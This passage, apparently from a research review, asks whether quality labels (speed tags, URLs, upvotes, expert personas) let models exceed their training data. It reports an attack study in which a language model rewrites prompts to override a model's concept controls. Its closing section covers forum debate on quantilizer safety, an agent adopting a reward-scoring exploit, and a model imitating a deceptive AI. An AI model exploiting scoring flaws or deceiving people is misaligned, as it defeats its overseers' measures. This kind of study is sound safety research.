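Testing prose takes more pairs because readers make mistakes. If readers pick the better of two texts 80% of the time, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and the number of pairs required rises from 783 to 2,178. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a payment of $75 for judgments of writing quality on ten pairs. At that price, judging 2,178 pairs would cost about $16,000.

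### Programs labelled 10 out of 10

Shypula and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They ranked the solutions to each problem by speed and tagged the fastest tenth "10/10", the next tenth "9/10" and so on. They then trained CodeLlama, an openly available code model, to turn a slow program into a faster one with a given tag. At test time they always requested 10/10. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter version. An incorrect program, or one slower than the original, counts as a speedup of 1.

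| Training data | Speedup, one try | Correct, one try | Speedup, best of eight | Correct, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no tags | 1.52× | 55% | 2.71× | 75% |
| 4,085 selected pairs, no tags | 1.43× | 71% | 3.43× | 85% |
| All pairs, with tags | 2.95× | 39% | 5.65× | 71% |

The first and third rows use the same programs, so the tags clearly helped. They mostly made success more frequent. With one try, the share of programs that became at least 10% faster rose from 13% to 32%, while the average speedup among those successes rose from roughly 5× to 7×. The model also wrote more programs that didn't work, and the scoring rule didn't penalise risky attempts.

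Upper-tail selection can explain all of these results. The requested 10/10 tag is within the range of the training data, and the conditioned model's 5.65× speedup is well below the 9.56× of the fastest human submissions. The conditioned model's lead over the model trained on selected pairs does not show that tags are better than filtering. The filter kept only 5% of the pairs, those with the largest speedup, which often start from a very slow program and may not end with a very fast one. A matched filter would have kept the pairs whose faster program had the 10/10 tag.

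The same paper reports that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 slightly exceeded the fastest human submissions, with a speedup of 9.64×. Shypula and colleagues had trained it without tags, on a small set of good pairs plus synthetic examples. It generated 39,129 programs, compared with 118,841 accepted human solutions. By the earlier formula for equal tries, a model that wrote programs like the fastest third of the human ones would be expected to have the fastest program on about half the problems, so this record isn't evidence of extrapolation either. *PerfCoder* (2025) uses the same 978 test programs and includes a setting with reinforcement learning, which is another possible cause of any gain there.

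Upvotes are a less reliable label than speed. *Trajectory-Conditioned SFT for writing Reddit Posts really well*, a blog post, describes fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter chat model on Reddit posts, each labeled with its number of upvotes. It reports that requesting 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 upvotes made a difference, but this was judged by eye, without baselines or a measurement of the level achieved. One generated post about a headache, requested at 100 upvotes, ends with an update from the emergency room. Another, advertising an app and requested at 10 upvotes, thanks readers for nonexistent comments. People add such edits after a post has attracted attention, so the model had probably learned some effects of popularity along with its causes. Before training, an experimenter should remove anything authors added after readers responded.

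### Labels during pretraining

Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then used the text alone so that the model would also work without addresses. An address is an indirect quality label. The table shows the average accuracy of their main 1.6-billion-parameter models over ten tasks.

| Pretraining | No address in the prompt | Suitable address in the prompt |
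|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| With addresses | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Most of the gain came from training with addresses, and it remained when the prompt didn't include one. A model trained on the top 70% of a larger pool of documents scored 56.0, and a standard model needed 50% more text to reach 56.7. Adding an address to the prompt raised the score by a further 0.5 points, but that is about one standard error for an average of this kind, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. The address in the prompt had a clearer effect when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 without an address, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site.

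Several of the addresses in the main test, including factquizmaster.com, were invented. The model therefore responded sensibly to labels that were not in its training data, which it could not have done with a separately learned code for each website. This is encouraging for extrapolation, but a simpler explanation is that the model recognised the task. A quiz site's name indicates that a question and a short factual answer will follow, but not that the answer will be better than any that quiz sites have published.

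Explicit quality scores would be easier to interpret. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) uses a classifier's score from 0 to 5 for educational value as one of its labels, and trains a control model with empty markers in the same position to test whether the extra tokens alone have an effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also uses a finer version, the classifier's unrounded score multiplied by ten. Both papers are about making pretraining more efficient, but researchers could also prompt models trained with the finer score using values above the highest in their data.

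In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues used labels to make a model easier to control. Their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate input channel for labels that specify which of 844 concepts should or should not appear in the next stretch of text. The text can't change these labels. During training, the researchers spliced documents together so that earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

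The experimenters tested the channel with attacks that added text to the prompt, meant to make the model drop the requested concept. In one attack, a language model repeatedly proposed new wording. Mancelle-3B kept 88% to 92% of its original concept score, depending on the channel's settings, while two stronger models that received the request as an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the cause, because its control had the same training data and nearly the same number of parameters as the model with the channel. After the attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the control scored at most 0.83.

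This is good evidence that labels in pretraining can give lasting control over what a model writes about. It doesn't show whether a model can exceed its data, because a concept is either requested or not, with no higher level to ask for. Mancelle-3B also did slightly worse on general tests than a comparable model (0.317 against 0.338), which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeating the training data nearly ten times. The channel would still be useful in a quality experiment if one of its inputs were a numerical grade, because a badly written prompt could not then override a request for good work. Labelling a dataset large enough to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself.

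### Prompts that name an expert

A user can also request quality by naming someone who produces it. Pearce and colleagues tried this by adding an author's name to the file Copilot was completing. Without a name, 6 of 25 completions had the security flaw. With the name of a well-known developer, 4 of 25 did, and with Pearce's own name, 11 of 24. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Requesting the code "in a secure manner" in a comment didn't help either, as 10 of 25 completions had the flaw. Explicit requests had little influence on this early model compared with one good or bad function in the same file.

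In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three chat models and a group of writers with graduate training write passages of up to 450 words in the style of each of 50 acclaimed authors, including Nobel laureates. Then, for 30 of these authors, the researchers fine-tuned one of the models on the author's complete works. In blind comparisons, 28 trained writers and 516 general readers chose between an AI passage and a human one. The paper reports odds ratios that divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so a ratio of r means a win rate of √r/(1 + √r). The table gives the win rates of the AI passages.

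| Readers and question | Author named in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning on one excellent author is filtered imitation, and the trained writers judged that it worked far better than asking for that author by name. The prompted models may have failed because of their chat training rather than because they couldn't select good writing. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the readers' dislike of the prompted passages to clichés. A base model, which has had no chat training, might respond differently to a famous name.

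The human passages were also written by people imitating the authors, not by the authors themselves, so a 58% win rate doesn't show that the model wrote as well as its training data, let alone better. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 52% to 63%. Even though the whole study collected 10,920 judgments, those from the trained writers would not have distinguished a 55% win rate from 50%.

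More recent experiments name a profession instead of a person. *Principled Personas* (2025) defines the expertise advantage as performance with an expert role minus performance without one, and argues that it should never be negative. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions with and without such roles. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.39 without a role and between 4.35 and 4.38 with one. The roles changed depth and clarity more than overall quality. With the best method of choosing a role, the depth rating rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the clarity rating fell from 4.90 to 4.55.

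In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and compared eight models with and without that role. With the role, scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in four models and by 8 to 11 in two, and hardly changed in the other two. All eight scored 17 to 30 points lower on following exact instructions such as word limits. The gains in depth remained after a correction for length, but a language model did the scoring, and it may have scored answers higher for sounding expert.

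All of these experiments request quality within the human range, so none of them tests extrapolation. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because developers train chat models to give good answers by default. A better test would ask a base model for work by a beginner, a competent professional, the best living expert, and someone better than any expert who has ever lived. As in the chess tests, asking for weak work would show whether the requested quality affects the output at all.

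### The top 5% or more than anyone has achieved

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post on an AI alignment forum, discusses what reward a developer should request when safety matters as well as ability. It considers agents that learn from recordings of people and then add their own attempts to the data. The post favors requesting a reward at the 95th percentile of those already observed. Such an agent would start near the top of the human range and improve as its own attempts raised that percentile.

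The case for safety rests on Russo's formula, which implies that requesting the top 5% makes a disaster at most 20 times as likely as it was in the data. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another post on the forum, points out that the same limit applies to ability. A model that picks from the top thousandth of ordinary plans needs about 1,000 tries for each plan, and may still not solve a problem that people almost never solve. A commenter adds that the guarantee is worthless if the possible harm has no upper limit. Another objection is that an agent that chooses every action from the top 5% may carry out a long plan that no person would have followed, because the factor of 20 can apply again at each step.

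Requesting more reward than anyone has achieved removes the guarantee, because the formula for the perfect learner becomes 0/0. The first post mentions this option in a footnote. Citing the Decision Transformer paper, it accepts that such requests sometimes give results somewhat beyond the human range, but predicts that agents will hit a limit on nearly all tasks unless they explore new strategies. The Seaquest scores show that the evidence for even this limited gain is weak. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* focuses more on the risk of what an extreme request might select. A model asked for an extraordinarily capable author could imitate a brilliant scientist who never existed, or a deceptive AI posing as one.

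The sharpest disagreement is about how quickly a conditioned agent would adopt a dangerous trick. A commenter imagines an agent that usually earns rewards around 100, then accidentally exploits a flaw in the scoring and receives 10,000. The commenter expects a capable model to learn from this one episode that very high rewards are possible, and to switch to the trick immediately. The author replies that the agent is trained to behave like its past high-reward episodes. If it has 10,000 episodes in memory, the top 5% contains 500, and only one of them used the trick.

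The author's argument holds for a perfect learner, but the delay is short. Suppose each new batch of 10,000 episodes replaces the last, and the trick always earns a reward in the top 5%. The number of episodes that use it then grows from 1 to 20, to 400, and to 8,000. Developers would have two batches to notice the problem. The author also suggests always keeping half of the memory for the original human recordings, which would slow the growth from twentyfold to tenfold. The commenter objects that a real network may generalise from one example in a way that a perfect learner would not, and this kind of calculation cannot rule that out.

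The experiments proposed on the forum would measure ability and safety together. The post suggests checking whether a quality-conditioned agent discovers a known exploit in the Atari game Qbert, and how suddenly it starts to use it. A commenter suggests NetHack, a difficult computer game with many recordings of human play, and adding exploits that the real game doesn't have. An experimenter could run both tests twice, requesting first a top 5% score and then a score above any in the data. If scores level off at the best recorded score, the higher request adds no ability. If they keep rising, the agent has gone beyond the behaviour that made the lower request seem safe.
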